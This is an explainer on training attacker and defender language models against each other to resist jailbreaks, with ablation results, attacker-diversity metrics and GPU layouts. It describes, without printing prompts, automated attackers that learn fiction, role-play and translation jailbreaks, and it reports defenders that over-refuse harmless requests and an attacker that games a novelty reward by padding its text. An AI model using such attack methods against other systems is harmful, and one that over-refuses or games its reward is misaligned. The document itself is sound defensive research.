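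Liu and colleagues address the worry about refusals by limiting each side's strategies. The defender must not refuse harmless requests, and the attacker must remain able to write harmless prompts. The theorem doesn't quite apply to this constrained game, although they say it "applies verbatim". Its proof compares the equilibrium defender with one that refuses everything, which the limits forbid. The limits may also forbid an attacker that sends a single harmful prompt every time.

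Two changes repair the proof for harmful prompts. The attacker uses the dangerous prompt only when it is given a harmful seed, and the replacement defender refuses only harmful prompts and leaves its other replies unchanged. The original argument then works if a prompt's text determines whether it's harmful.

Liu and colleagues argue that large enough penalties for breaking the limits bring the result close to an equilibrium of the constrained game. They also report that the defender's replies were harmless almost 100% of the time late in training, but that figure covers only attacks from the opponent it trained with, not attacks that this opponent never found.

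### Two models updated at the same time

AdvGame keeps the attacker and defender in separate weights and updates both at every step. The judge's comparisons supply the training data. The winning and losing replies to each prompt form a pair for the defender, and the two prompts form a pair for the attacker. Both models then minimise the DPO loss:

loss = −log σ(β × [log(probability of winner ÷ its starting probability) − log(probability of loser ÷ its starting probability)])

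Here σ(x) is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x), the curve in the Bradley-Terry formula. The loss falls as the model makes the winner more likely and the loser less likely, compared with the starting model. The judge compares the two attacks by the better reply to each, so the attacker trains against a slightly stronger defender than the current one. Paulus and colleagues found that this gave a slightly better result.

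The newest weights don't generate the prompts and replies. A running average of recent weights does, so a sudden change in one model has less effect on what the other sees. DPO can learn from text that slightly different weights produced, which makes this possible. Paulus and colleagues changed one part of the method at a time on a 7-billion-weight Qwen model:

| Version | WildJailbreak, harmful answers | HarmBench, harmful answers |
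|---|---|---|
| Full method | 8.5% | 4.7% |
| Attacker learns the output format but not how to win | 16.6% | 5.1% |
| Judge scores each reply separately | 30.8% | 14.1% |
| Newest weights generate the text | 49.5% | 19.9% |

These tests isolate the effect of the judge's comparisons, unlike tests of whole methods. The comparisons helped considerably, and the running average mattered even more. Letting the attacker learn halved the harmful answers on WildJailbreak but made almost no difference on HarmBench. Paulus and colleagues don't report how much these figures vary between runs, so the smaller differences could be chance.

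Updating both models at once prevents either from training for long against an outdated opponent. It also gives developers a separate attacker that they can use to test other models, but they have to train two models at the same time.

### Two models taking turns in short blocks

AdvGRPO and MAGIC also use separate weights, but they freeze one model while the other trains for a short block. Each block in AdvGRPO lasts 10 steps. During the attacker's block, the attacker writes eight prompts for each harmful objective and learns from the frozen defender's replies. During the defender's block, half of the objectives are harmful requests that the attacker rewrites, and half are harmless requests that go to the defender unchanged.

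MAGIC's attacker rewrites harmless requests as well. The two methods also seem to differ in how they form the groups that GRPO compares. In MAGIC's defender blocks, the attacker writes one prompt and the defender writes several replies to it. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe running the whole exchange eight times for each objective, so the defender's replies would answer eight different attacks. A reply could then score well just because the attack was weak, which makes the advantage a noisier measure of the defender's performance.

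Both methods train the attacker on its own before the loop begins. In AdvGRPO, the attacker therefore wins often at first. The defender then catches up, and the rewards fluctuate before levelling off after about 500 steps. Bullwinkel and colleagues keep the version of the defender reached when the attack reward begins to level off. They warn that further training could overfit the defender to the attacker's narrow set of strategies.

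In MAGIC's ablation, an attacker that kept learning made the defender more useful but less safe, whereas in AdvGame a learning attacker made the defender safer. Wen and colleagues trained one 7-billion-weight Qwen defender against an attacker that kept learning and another against an attacker that stayed frozen after its initial training. The first defender gave harmful answers to 19.8% of disguised harmful requests, compared with 12.7% for the second. But it also answered 94.5% of the harmless requests in XSTest, compared with 81.2%, and its chat win rate was 33.2%, compared with 23.5%.

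Wen and colleagues also found that private reasoning suited the attacker but not the defender. When they required both models to use it, the defender answered only 70.0% of the XSTest requests. Developers should therefore test private reasoning separately for each role and each model family.

### Normalising each reward separately

Bullwinkel and colleagues treat the attack reward and the reward for the attacker's own prompt as separate channels, and normalise each before combining them:

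channel score = (reward − average for that channel in the group) ÷ standard deviation for that channel in the group

combined score = sum of (channel weight × channel score)

advantage = (combined score − average in the batch) ÷ standard deviation in the batch

The attack reward has a weight of 1 and the prompt reward a weight of 0.5. A made-up group of four prompts shows why the order matters. The attack rewards differ by only 0.1, while the prompt rewards differ by 0.6.

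| Prompt | Attack reward | Prompt reward | Advantage if rewards are added first | Combined score if each is normalised first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.9 | +0.63 | −0.5 |
| B | 0 | 0.3 | −1.26 | −1.5 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.9 | +1.26 | +1.5 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.63 | +0.5 |

Prompt A failed completely, and prompt D had a little success. Adding the rewards before normalising them would encourage A and discourage D, because the prompt reward varies more and outweighs the attack reward. Normalising each reward first would encourage D and discourage A. However, a difference of 0.1 may be only noise in the judge's scores, and normalising enlarges it.

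The change should mainly affect the attacker. Each of the defender's groups contains either harmful or harmless objectives, so it has only one channel, and no channel can outweigh another.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the parts of AdvGRPO by removing them one at a time and training each version three times with different random seeds. The figures after ± are standard deviations across the three runs.

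| Version | WildJailbreak, harmful answers (%) | HarmBench, harmful answers (%) | DAN, harmful answers (%) | XSTest, harmless requests answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 21.8 ± 5.4 | 4.9 ± 1.2 | 22.9 ± 5.8 | 95.6 ± 1.8 |
| Rewards added before normalising | 30.4 ± 14.9 | 5.9 ± 5.0 | 27.3 ± 4.3 | 96.8 ± 2.1 |
| Models switch every step | 22.9 ± 6.6 | 6.0 ± 1.8 | 28.2 ± 5.9 | 96.3 ± 1.0 |
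| Attacker not trained beforehand | 32.1 ± 16.9 | 7.1 ± 1.5 | 29.4 ± 6.0 | 96.9 ± 1.0 |

The full method has the lowest average on all three safety measures, and Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that separate normalisation is especially important. The spread makes that conclusion uncertain. On WildJailbreak, separate normalisation appears to reduce harmful answers by 8.6 percentage points. The standard error estimates how much such a difference would vary by chance if they repeated the experiment with new seeds:

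difference = 30.4 − 21.8 = 8.6

standard error = √(5.4² ÷ 3 + 14.9² ÷ 3) = √(9.72 + 74.00) ≈ 9.15

The difference is smaller than its standard error, so we can't tell from three runs whether separate normalisation helped. The strongest result in the table is the 2.2-point difference on HarmBench from training the attacker beforehand. Its standard error is about 1.1, which makes it suggestive but still weak evidence with so few runs. Switching every step instead of every 10 steps made almost no difference on WildJailbreak.

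### Should the two roles share weights?

Wen and colleagues argue that sharing weights inevitably creates gradient conflicts. A gradient is the direction in which a small change to the weights would improve a model's reward fastest. When one model plays both roles, the update adds the attacker's gradient to the defender's. Where the two gradients point in opposite directions, they cancel out, and neither role improves as much as it could.

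However, opposed rewards don't necessarily produce opposed gradients. The attacker and defender write different texts under different instructions, and some skills help both, such as recognising the purpose of a disguised request. Similarly, a chess program can get better at playing both White and Black with one set of weights. Wen and colleagues assert the conflict without measuring it, and their ablation doesn't include a version of MAGIC with shared weights.

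Paulus and colleagues raise another concern, that an attacker may learn to refuse from the defender. Self-RedTeam's Llama model refused to write a quarter of its attacks, but these refusals aren't clear evidence against sharing, because ordinary Llama models also refuse this task before any co-training. Paulus and colleagues used a version without safety training as their attacker for this reason.

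The closest available comparison is between Self-RedTeam and a version of AdvGame that uses GRPO and separate weights. When each was used to train the 7-billion-weight Qwen model, 41.1% of answers on WildJailbreak were harmful for Self-RedTeam and 22.3% for the AdvGame version. The rewards and the judge also differed, so separate weights may not explain the gap. To settle the question, someone would have to train the same method with shared weights and with separate weights, and change nothing else.

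A stronger practical argument for separate weights is that anyone who gets a copy of a self-play defender also gets its attacker, while developers with two models can release the defender and keep the attacker private. Paulus and colleagues go further, saying that a model able to write harmful attacks is necessarily unsafe as a defender. That seems too strong, since a model can write a deceptive request for dangerous instructions without being willing to supply them.

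### Should one side's gain be the other's loss?

Paulus and colleagues object to zero-sum rewards because an attacker could win with gibberish, but whether it could depends on the judge. The objection applies to their own judge, which favors good deflections and helpful answers. Self-RedTeam's labels don't measure quality, so gibberish should usually count as harmless and as an answer, not a refusal. With the earlier illustrative values, an attacker that turned a harmful request into gibberish would earn 0, versus 2.00 for getting a harmful answer. With a harmless request, it would earn −1.00, the same as if the defender had answered properly. The attacker could therefore earn much more from other attacks.

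Paulus and colleagues' ablations don't include a zero-sum version of AdvGame. MAGIC uses zero-sum rewards apart from a small term for the attacker's format, and its defender still answered nearly all harmless requests. Zero-sum rewards can therefore work in practice, but a team whose judge grades the quality of replies should still check how much reward the attacker would get from nonsense.

### Why GRPO was unstable in AdvGame but not in AdvGRPO

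Paulus and colleagues chose DPO after GRPO produced erratic rewards and weaker defenders. On Qwen, the GRPO version gave harmful answers to 22.3% of disguised harmful requests, compared with 8.5% for DPO. On Llama, the GRPO defender gave harmful answers only 1.5% of the time, but it answered just 45.6% of disguised harmless requests, down from 98.8% before training. Using the running average of weights raised the Qwen version's harmful answers to 55.6%. The averaging helped DPO but hurt GRPO because GRPO learns best from text that the current weights have just written.

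Bullwinkel and colleagues report no such trouble. They list the attacker's earlier training, the separate normalisation and the alternating blocks as likely reasons for AdvGRPO's success. For example, an attacker that starts out strong wins often enough to give the defender varied rewards to learn from.

Their ablation doesn't confirm this explanation, because training remained stable whichever of the three they removed. Any two of them may be enough, or the cause may be something every version shared, such as the detailed rubric, GPT-4.1 as the judge, or the LoRA adapters, which restrict how the weights can change. Paulus and colleagues acknowledge that better rewards or settings might make GRPO work in AdvGame.

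The two teams also looked for different signs of instability. Bullwinkel and colleagues called a run stable if the defender stayed helpful on harmless requests, while Paulus and colleagues looked at fluctuations in both models' rewards. Two of the AdvGRPO versions passed the helpfulness test, but their safety was still unpredictable, with standard deviations of about 15 and 17 points on WildJailbreak.

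### One attacker against several defenders

An attacker trained against only one defender may learn tricks that work only on that model. Developers can send each attack to several defenders and reward the attacker for the share it beats, so an attack that beats three of four defenders earns 0.75. This favours attacks that work widely, and the attacker can still learn from the weaker defenders when the strongest one resists every attack. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that earlier research on prompt injection used rewards from several target models because successful attacks were rare.

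The defenders can all learn from the same attacks, so one attacker can serve several models in development. But each attack then needs a reply and a verdict for every defender, so the computing for these steps grows with the number of defenders. The attacker may also get most of its reward from the weakest defender and train too little against the one that matters most, unless developers give the stronger defenders more weight. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that a varied pool of defenders could improve both the attacks and the defence, but they haven't tested this.

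## Keeping the attacker strong and varied

The training loop stalls when the attacker is too weak, because GRPO provides no learning signal from a group of attempts that all fail. If each attack has a 1% chance of working, a group of eight has only an 8% chance of containing a success, compared with 83% if each attack has a 20% chance. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that when both models start untrained, the defender pulls ahead, because stopping weak attacks is easier than discovering new ones.

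The attacker also has to vary its attacks, or the defender will overfit to its favourite trick.

### Training the attacker first

Before co-training, AdvGRPO trains the attacker alone for 200 steps against a frozen GPT-4.1, which is stronger than the 7-billion-parameter defender the attacker will face later. While its attacks are still failing, the attacker learns from the reward for its own prompts.

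This training raised a 14-billion-parameter Qwen attacker's success rate against GPT-4.1 from 23.3% to 79.1% of harmful requests, with one message per request. The attacker also succeeded on 69% to 78% of requests against three models it had never trained against. A version of the same Qwen model without the safety training that makes it refuse succeeded on only 22.5% of requests, so an attacker has to learn how to attack as well as be willing to.

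*AgentSafeEvo* (2026), a method for training agents that use tools, also prepares the attacker before co-training begins. The attacker has to write the user's request, the tool descriptions and the tools' results, and supervised fine-tuning teaches it to make these consistent.

Developers can instead slow the defender's training. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) co-trained an unprepared 14-billion-weight attacker with a small defender. The attacker wrote 16 attacks per request, which made at least one success more likely, and was updated twice as often as the defender. At first, only about 4% of attacks succeeded, and 39% of groups contained both successes and failures. By the end, these figures were 40% and 89%.

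### Using a larger attacker

Bullwinkel and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-weight defender against attackers of two sizes:

| Measure | 7-billion-weight attacker | 14-billion-weight attacker |
|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak, harmful answers | 31.7% | 21.2% |
| HarmBench, harmful answers | 8.1% | 4.7% |
| DAN, harmful answers | 25.7% | 24.0% |
| WildJailbreak, harmless requests answered | 95.6% | 88.8% |
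| XSTest, harmless requests answered | 95.6% | 93.6% |

The larger attacker produced a safer defender that also refused more harmless requests, but each column comes from a single run. If the standard deviation of 5.4 points from the WildJailbreak ablation applies to both attackers, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 7.6 points, so a gap of 10.5 points could be partly chance.

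The extra refusals may come from the choice of training prompts. AdvGRPO's attacker rewrites only harmful requests, so a better attacker may make the defender more likely to refuse anything elaborately worded. The results fit this explanation. The share of harmless requests answered fell by 6.8 points on WildJailbreak, where the requests are written to look suspicious, but by only 2 points on XSTest, where they are plainly worded. A team that moves to a stronger attacker should therefore have it rewrite harmless requests too.

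The larger attacker made almost no difference on DAN's role-play jailbreaks. Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect that the training attacks were too narrow to prepare the defender for them.

### Measuring variety

The simplest measure of variety is word overlap. Self-BLEU, a common version, compares each attack with the others and scores how many short sequences of words they share. A low score means the wording varies, but two attacks can express the same idea in different words.

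Sentence embeddings come closer to measuring meaning. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine distance between two lists is 0 if they point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. Tava uses it to calculate how much variety an attacker has kept:

diversity retention = average distance between the trained attacker's attacks on the same request ÷ the same average for the untrained attacker

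A value of 1 means no loss, and Tava treats a value below 0.75 as a warning.

Another approach is to label each attack with its main tactic and calculate the effective number of tactics:

H = −(sum over tactics of share × log₂ share)

effective number of tactics = 2^H

An attacker that uses four tactics equally often has an effective number of 4. If it uses one of them 85% of the time and each of the others 5%, the effective number falls to 1.8.

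Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o sort about 250 attacks from each of two attackers into 35 published tactics. The self-play attacker used its five main tactics for 29.8%, 27.6%, 24.4%, 10.7% and 6.7% of its attacks:

H ≈ 0.52 + 0.51 + 0.50 + 0.35 + 0.26 + 0.06 for the rest = 2.20

effective number of tactics = 2^2.20 ≈ 4.6

The other attacker had trained against a fixed defender. It used one tactic, placing the request inside a detailed story, for 86.3% of its attacks, and its effective number was 1.9.

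These measures can disagree. In the follow-up experiment *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) found that the average embedding distance between a co-trained attacker's attacks fell by about half. By the end, more than 80% of the attacks opened with the same four words. Yet a measure based on shared three-word sequences hardly changed, because attacks on the same request had few such sequences in common even at the start.

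Embedding distance can overstate the loss of variety, because longer attacks tend to be closer together and attackers often write longer attacks as they train. In Tava's first experiment, comparing attacks of similar length raised measured diversity retention from 0.61–0.63 to 0.68–0.72. The attackers had still lost variety, but less than it appeared before the correction. Developers should use more than one measure and read a sample of the attacks.

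### Does co-training keep attacks varied?

Liu and colleagues conclude that training against a changing defender keeps attacks varied, because old attacks stop working as the defender learns. But their self-play attacker without private reasoning produced less varied attacks than one trained against a fixed defender, so a changing defender isn't enough by itself.

Bullwinkel and colleagues report the opposite, that AdvGRPO's attacker settles on a few approaches. It usually presented the harmful request as research for a thriller or crime novel. They tried two remedies that act on token entropy, which measures how unpredictable the model's next token is:

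- An entropy bonus rewards unpredictability in the first five tokens, where the attacker usually chooses its approach. It raised the average embedding distance from 0.30 to 0.34 but cut attack success from 83.9% to 73.4%. The attacker wrote about documentaries and training courses as well as novels, but it still placed every request in an innocent fictional or professional setting. A larger bonus made its text incoherent.
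- Entropy-flow optimization rescales the updates to keep entropy steady. It left both embedding distance and attack success almost unchanged.

These attackers trained against a fixed GPT-4.1, so the test doesn't show how the remedies would work in co-training. It also doesn't contradict Liu and colleagues, who found a similar loss of variety with a fixed defender.

Tava's first experiment provides better evidence that co-training can make attacks less varied. Three co-trained attackers ended with diversity retention between 0.61 and 0.63, even as they became much more successful. Requests framed as fiction or as hypothetical questions rose from 14% to 63% of successful attacks.

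The follow-up compared co-training directly with a frozen defender:

| Attacker updates | Diversity retention, co-trained | Diversity retention, frozen defender |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| 24 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

Co-training delayed the loss but didn't prevent it. The length of the delay is uncertain, because each column comes from one run. The co-trained attacker first fell below 0.75 after 16 updates, and the other attacker after 10. In the first experiment, however, the three co-trained attackers fell below 0.75 after 10 to 12 updates.

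Tava traces the loss of variety to a reward that depends only on success. In all 72 updates checked from the first experiment, successful attacks resembled one another more than attacks in general did. In the follow-up, attacks that most resembled an earlier success worked 10 to 14 percentage points more often than other attacks, whether or not the defender was learning. Each update therefore moves the attacker towards what has already worked. Late in co-training, attacks with the most common opening succeeded 62% of the time and the rest 52%. The attacker was abandoning approaches that still worked about half the time because another worked slightly better.

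Several differences could explain why Self-RedTeam's attacker stayed varied:

- **Amount of training.** Liu and colleagues may have stopped before variety collapsed. Halving the attacker's learning rate in Tava's follow-up left it with diversity retention of 0.71 after 24 updates, compared with 0.55 at the full rate.
- **Strength of the defender.** Tava's defender had only about 12 small training steps per update, and attacks kept succeeding, so the attacker had little reason to change. This can't be the whole explanation, because AdvGRPO's defender did learn to resist.
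- **The attacker's task.** Self-RedTeam's attacker reasons privately and also rewrites harmless requests. Tava's attacker does neither.

Private reasoning has the most direct support, because variety fell when Liu and colleagues removed it. Adding only private reasoning to Tava's attacker would be a good test.

### Rewarding new tactics

If the reward causes the loss of variety, developers can change the reward. Beutel and colleagues did this in 2024 by having the attacker make several attempts at each goal and paying it for trying something new:

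novelty reward = 1 − similarity to the most similar earlier attempt

They first remove the part of each embedding that reflects the goal, so the comparison covers mainly style and tactics. They then multiply the novelty reward by the success reward, so a new attack that fails earns little.

The table gives their results for jailbreaks against a fixed GPT-4 Turbo. Higher style scores mean more variety.

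| Attacker | Success per attempt | Variety of style |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted but not trained | 1% | 0.67 |
| Rewarded for success | 96% | 0.05 |
| Rewarded for success, a specific goal and similarity to an example | 89% | 0.31 |
| Same rewards plus novelty of style | 79% | 0.48 |

The novelty reward made attacks more varied but somewhat less successful. However, the attacker learned to earn the reward by adding arbitrary text, so Beutel and colleagues also penalised long attacks. They trained only the attacker, so their results don't show whether a defender learns more from more varied attacks.

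Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest adding a similar reward to AdvGRPO, or giving the attacker different instructions during training. The second idea would be easy to try, because AdvGRPO's judge already scores whether a prompt follows the tactic in the attacker's instructions. The program could assign tactics at random, which would stop the attacker from using the same one every time.

In *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) question whether a novelty reward is necessary. They compared their self-play attacker with Jailbreak-R1, a 2025 attacker that trains with a diversity reward, and found nearly equal variety scores. They conclude that co-training alone is enough. But they measured variety only with Self-BLEU, which is based on word overlap, and that kind of measure missed the collapse in Tava's follow-up.

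### Replaying past failures

Wang and colleagues' method, Safety Self-Play, also keeps a record of what each role found difficult. One model plays both roles, and a judge scores each reply from 1 for a safe refusal to 5 for full compliance with a harmful request. The program stores two kinds of failure:

- If the attacker gets a low reward, the program saves the harmful goal so that the attacker can try again.
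- If the defender gets a low reward, the program saves the attack so that the defender can face it again.

The program then chooses which items to replay by calculating a priority for each:

priority = (1 − latest reward) + c × √(ln N ÷ (n + 1))

N is the number of items in the pool, n is the number of times the program has replayed this one, and c sets how strongly it favours items it has rarely replayed. Suppose the pool holds 1,000 attacks and c is 0.5. If the defender earned 0.25 on an attack that the program has replayed eight times, that attack has a priority of 1.19. If the defender earned 0.5 on an attack that the program has never replayed, that attack has a priority of 1.81, so it comes first even though the defender did better on it. After each replay, the program updates the item's reward and deletes the item if the model now does well enough.

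Wang and colleagues tested a 7-billion-weight Qwen defender against six kinds of jailbreak:

| Version | Range of attack success rates |
|---|---|
| Full method | 1.3% to 3.0% |
| Replay without the priority formula | 3.5% to 4.8% |
| No replay | 4.3% to 5.8% |
| No shared model for the two roles | 4.9% to 7.1% |

Replay helped against every kind of attack, and the priority formula mattered more than replay itself. The formula was less useful on a Mistral model, where the version without it did slightly better on three of the six kinds of attack. The last row is also evidence for sharing weights between attacker and defender, a question that other comparisons left unsettled.

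The low success rates may come partly from over-refusal. The training goals were all harmful, and the trained Qwen defender refused 25.3% of the harmless requests in the over-refusal benchmark OR-Bench. Wang and colleagues report higher rates for four other defences but don't give the original model's rate, so it's unclear how much the training increased over-refusal.

### When the models go round in circles

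Even a strong and varied attacker may not produce lasting progress if the defender loses old defenses as it learns new ones. This can happen in a small game where the attacker has two tactics, role-play and translation, and the defender can guard against only one at a time.

| Attack | Defender guards against role-play | Defender guards against translation |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play | Fails | Succeeds |
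| Translation | Succeeds | Fails |

If each side trains only against the other's latest version, they go round in a circle:

1. The attacker uses role-play, so the defender learns to guard against it.
2. Role-play stops earning rewards, so the attacker switches to translation.
3. The defender learns to guard against translation and loses its guard against role-play.
4. The attacker goes back to role-play, and the cycle starts again.

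Let p be the share of attacks that use role-play and q the share of the time that the defender guards against it:

attack success rate = p × (1 − q) + (1 − p) × q

The attacker gains by increasing p whenever q is below ½, and the defender gains by increasing q whenever p is above ½. The equilibrium is at p = q = ½, where half of the attacks succeed whatever the attacker does. But even in this simple game, training with small simultaneous updates circles the equilibrium instead of settling on it.

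Keeping past attackers in training helps because the defender can no longer improve by forgetting how to stop old attacks. Suppose half of the training attacks come from the current attacker, which uses translation, and half from a saved attacker, which uses role-play. A defender that guards against only one tactic stops only half of the attacks, whichever tactic it is. If each side trains equally against all past versions of the other, the average strategies in this game approach the equilibrium.

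A language model can also learn both defences, which the small game doesn't allow. Against the current attacker alone, defending only against translation stops every attack, so the model earns no extra reward for keeping the older defence. Against the mixed pool, a model with both defences stops every attack, while one that defends only against translation stops only half.

With LoRA, developers can save each past attacker as a small set of adapters and have it write new attacks. Saving the attacks themselves is simpler, but the defender may memorise them. Safety Self-Play's pool gives only partial protection, because the program deletes an attack once the defender can handle it. If the defender later forgets that defence, the attacker has to rediscover the weakness, so keeping a sample of solved attacks would be safer.

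*CoDeL* (Yang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) trains agents on a changing population of prompt injections. The program searches for injections that still beat the current defender, especially ones the defender notices late, and each defender update makes some of them obsolete. The search keeps training focused on current weaknesses, but a team that used only the newest injections would have the same problem with forgetting.

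Attack success can rise and fall both when the attacker develops new tactics and when it returns to old ones. To tell these apart, developers can run every saved attacker against the latest defender. If older attackers start succeeding again, the defender has lost some of its earlier resistance. The table lists this and other warning signs, with the causes to check first.

| Warning sign | Likely cause | What to try |
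|---|---|---|
| Nearly every attack fails | The attacker is too weak, or the defender learns too fast | Train the attacker alone first, allow more attempts per scenario, or update the defender less often |
| Attacks keep succeeding however long the defender trains | The defender's updates are too small | Give the defender more training per iteration |
| Success rises while embedding distance or the effective number of tactics falls | The reward depends only on success | Reward new tactics or assign them at random |
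| Word overlap looks normal, but many attacks have the same opening or story | The measure misses similar tactics | Count openings and tactics, and read a sample |
| Attacks grow longer without using new tactics | The attacker is padding its text to look original | Penalise length |
| The attacker's text becomes incoherent | The entropy bonus is too large | Reduce the bonus |
| The defender refuses more disguised harmless requests | The attacker rewrites only harmful requests | Have it rewrite harmless ones too |
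| Older attackers start winning again | The defender has forgotten earlier defences | Train against a pool of past attackers and keep some solved attacks |

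## Arranging the loop on rented computers

Training two models against each other takes several graphics processors (GPUs), which most teams rent from a cloud provider. The team has to decide which GPUs do which job and when. A bad arrangement can leave expensive GPUs idle for much of each step or give unauthorized people access to the attacker's weights.

### The parts and what passes between them

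A loop that trains two separate models needs these parts:

- Two generation engines, one for each model. An engine is a program, such as vLLM, that holds a model's weights on GPUs and writes text for many prompts at once.
- A judge, which may run on the team's own GPUs or at another company.
- Two trainers, which calculate the updates to each model's weights.
- Sandboxes, if the defender is an agent. These are isolated computers where it can run commands and send email without affecting anything real.
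- Storage for transcripts and for checkpoints, which are saved copies of the models from which training can restart.
- A controller, the ordinary program that passes work between the other parts.

Suppose both models learn at every step, and the controller draws 32 scenarios like the bicycle page:

1. The controller sends each scenario to the attacker's engine eight times. The engine returns 256 comments, the probability it gave each token, and the version number of its weights.
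2. The controller inserts each comment into a copy of the page and sends the copies to the defender's engine, which returns the same kinds of information with its summaries.
3. If the task involves tools, the controller passes each tool call to a sandbox and returns the result to the defender, until the defender finishes.
4. The judge reads each exchange and gives a verdict, which the controller converts into rewards.
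5. The controller stores the transcripts. It sends the attacker's text and rewards to the attacker's trainer, and the defender's to the defender's trainer.
6. Each trainer updates its model, raises the version number and copies the new weights to that model's engine.

The text for the whole batch takes up perhaps two megabytes, while a model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 GB at the usual 2 bytes per weight. Copying the model over a connection of 50 gigabits per second takes at least 2.2 seconds. If the team trains only LoRA adapters, it has to copy only the adapters, which take up about 0.3 GB with the settings used in AdvGRPO.

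Most training software is built for a single model. *Stronger-MAS* (2025) makes this point about four popular frameworks, and its own system adds a router that sends each model's text to the right trainer. In *Dr. MAS*, Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built a similar system for models that cooperate. A team that trains its models in alternating blocks can often use ordinary software, because the frozen opponent is just part of the reward calculation. In *SafeReview*, for example, Xin and colleagues run the defender as the attacker's "reward model".

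### How much memory the loop needs

Training takes far more memory than generating text. *CTRL* (Yang, Li and Wen, 2026) puts the usual requirement at 16 bytes per weight. That covers the weight itself (2 bytes), its gradient (2), a more precise copy of the weight (4) and two running averages that the Adam training algorithm keeps (8).

The table shows the estimated memory for an attacker, a defender and a judge with 7 billion weights each. The LoRA column is based on adapters like AdvGRPO's, with about 160 million trainable weights per model.

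| Part | Training all weights | Training LoRA adapters |
|---|---|---|
| Two trainers | 224 GB | 33 GB |
| Two starting models for the KL penalty | 28 GB | 0 |
| Two generation engines | 28 GB | 28 GB |
| Judge | 14 GB | 14 GB |
| Total | 294 GB | 75 GB |

The engines also need working memory to store intermediate results for every token, which avoids recalculating them. This takes about 57 kilobytes per token for Qwen2.5-7B, so 256 exchanges of 2,000 tokens in progress add 29 GB per engine and bring the first total to about 353 GB. The trainers need working memory too, in an amount that depends on batch size and text length.

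Four 80 GB GPUs have 320 GB of memory in total, so they can't hold the first version all at once, but the LoRA version fits easily. Bullwinkel and colleagues used four 80 GB A100s for AdvGRPO. Their judge, GPT-4.1, ran elsewhere and used none of this memory.

Using one model for both roles cuts the first total in the table from 294 GB to 154 GB. Liu and colleagues say they chose this design for Self-RedTeam partly so that researchers with few GPUs could use it. If two models train in alternating blocks, the program can move the frozen model's training state to the computer's main memory, which reduces the total to 168 GB.

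### Taking turns or working side by side

Self-RedTeam runs on four H200 GPUs with 141 GB of memory each. Generation, judging and training take turns on these GPUs, and the program loads each part when it's needed and unloads it afterwards. If two models with 7 billion weights each shared GPUs this way, generating and judging would need about 100 GB, and training one model would then need 126 GB plus working memory, so the loop would never need all 353 GB at once.

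The drawback is the time spent switching. Yang and colleagues measured it in verl, a widely used open-source framework, while training single models on mathematics and coding. Switching took 21% of each step when replies averaged 70 tokens, but only 1% when they ran to thousands of tokens. Jailbreak training is closer to the short-reply case, since Bullwinkel and colleagues limit attacks and replies to about 500 tokens each. It also requires loading and unloading more models.

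For half of each iteration, SafeReview trains the attacker on four H100s while another four run the reviewing model that the attacker is trying to fool. The reviewer does far more work. For each paper, it reviews eight altered copies and one clean copy four times each, which makes 36 reviews of a text that averages about 10,000 tokens. The attacker writes at most 256 tokens at a time. Because the reviewer has its own GPUs, it can stay loaded between batches. In the other half of the iteration, the reviewer trains on all eight GPUs.

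Using separate GPUs for generation and training avoids switching between the two, but it can be hard to divide the GPUs in the right proportion. Suppose generation is 65% of the work and training is 35%. With four GPUs, the best division is two and two, and the training GPUs then spend almost half their time waiting. With twenty GPUs, thirteen could generate and seven could train, and none would have to wait.

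Yang and colleagues also tested CTRL, an arrangement in which every GPU generates and trains at the same time. This can work because the two jobs rely mainly on different parts of a GPU. Generation spends most of its time reading weights from memory, while training spends most of its time calculating. On H100s, the circuits that multiply matrices were active 10% of the time during generation and 56% during training. To make room for both jobs, CTRL keeps the training data in the computer's main memory and loads the model onto the GPU a few layers at a time.

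The table compares the three arrangements on four GPUs, in tokens processed per second. All three use the same training code and allow generation to run slightly ahead of training.

| Average reply | GPUs | Taking turns | Two GPUs for each job | Both jobs on every GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 tokens | RTX 4090 | 2,010 | 2,432 | 2,703 |
| about 660 tokens | RTX 4090 | 1,724 | 2,156 | 2,176 |
| about 660 tokens | A800 | 2,549 | 3,164 | 3,136 |
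| about 1,600 tokens | H100 | 5,941 | 6,759 | 7,468 |
| about 8,500 tokens | H100 | 4,656 | 3,938 | 5,129 |
| about 9,400 tokens | A800 | 2,593 | 2,148 | 3,018 |

Using separate GPUs was 14% to 25% faster than taking turns when replies were short or moderate, but slower when the models wrote long reasoning, because one pair of GPUs then waited longer for the other. Running both jobs on every GPU was fastest in five of the six rows, but in another test, with 64 short replies per step instead of 256, using separate GPUs was 16% faster.

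These results come from training one model on mathematics and code, so they are only a rough guide to a loop with two models and a judge. Taking turns suits a team with a single machine, and it's the only choice if the parts don't fit in memory together. Separate GPUs make more sense when one part, such as SafeReview's reviewer, is in constant use, and when the team has enough GPUs to divide them well.

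The training schedule also affects whether the two trainers should share GPUs. If the models train in alternating blocks, giving each trainer its own GPUs would leave half of them idle at any time, so the trainers should share. If both models update at every step, as in AdvGame, separate trainers can keep both sets of GPUs in use.

### Why GPUs wait

In a simple loop, training can't start until the slowest exchange has finished. Suppose an engine handles eight exchanges at once. Seven take 20 seconds and one takes 100. Over those 100 seconds, the engine uses only 30% of its capacity for exchanges. In practice, reply lengths can vary widely. When Yang and colleagues trained a reasoning model with 8 billion weights, half of its replies were shorter than about 8,500 tokens, but 19% reached the limit of 16,384.

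*FlexMARL* (2026) points out that exchanges between models make the delays worse, because each model has to wait for the one before it. An attack with three messages takes six rounds of generation in sequence. An agent may also have to wait for a web page to load or a program to finish, and its GPU can't work on that exchange in the meantime.

Some of this waiting is easy to remove. The controller can start more exchanges than the engine can handle at once, so a new one begins whenever another ends. It can also end an exchange early once the attack has clearly worked. Bullwinkel and colleagues do this when the attack reward passes 0.9.

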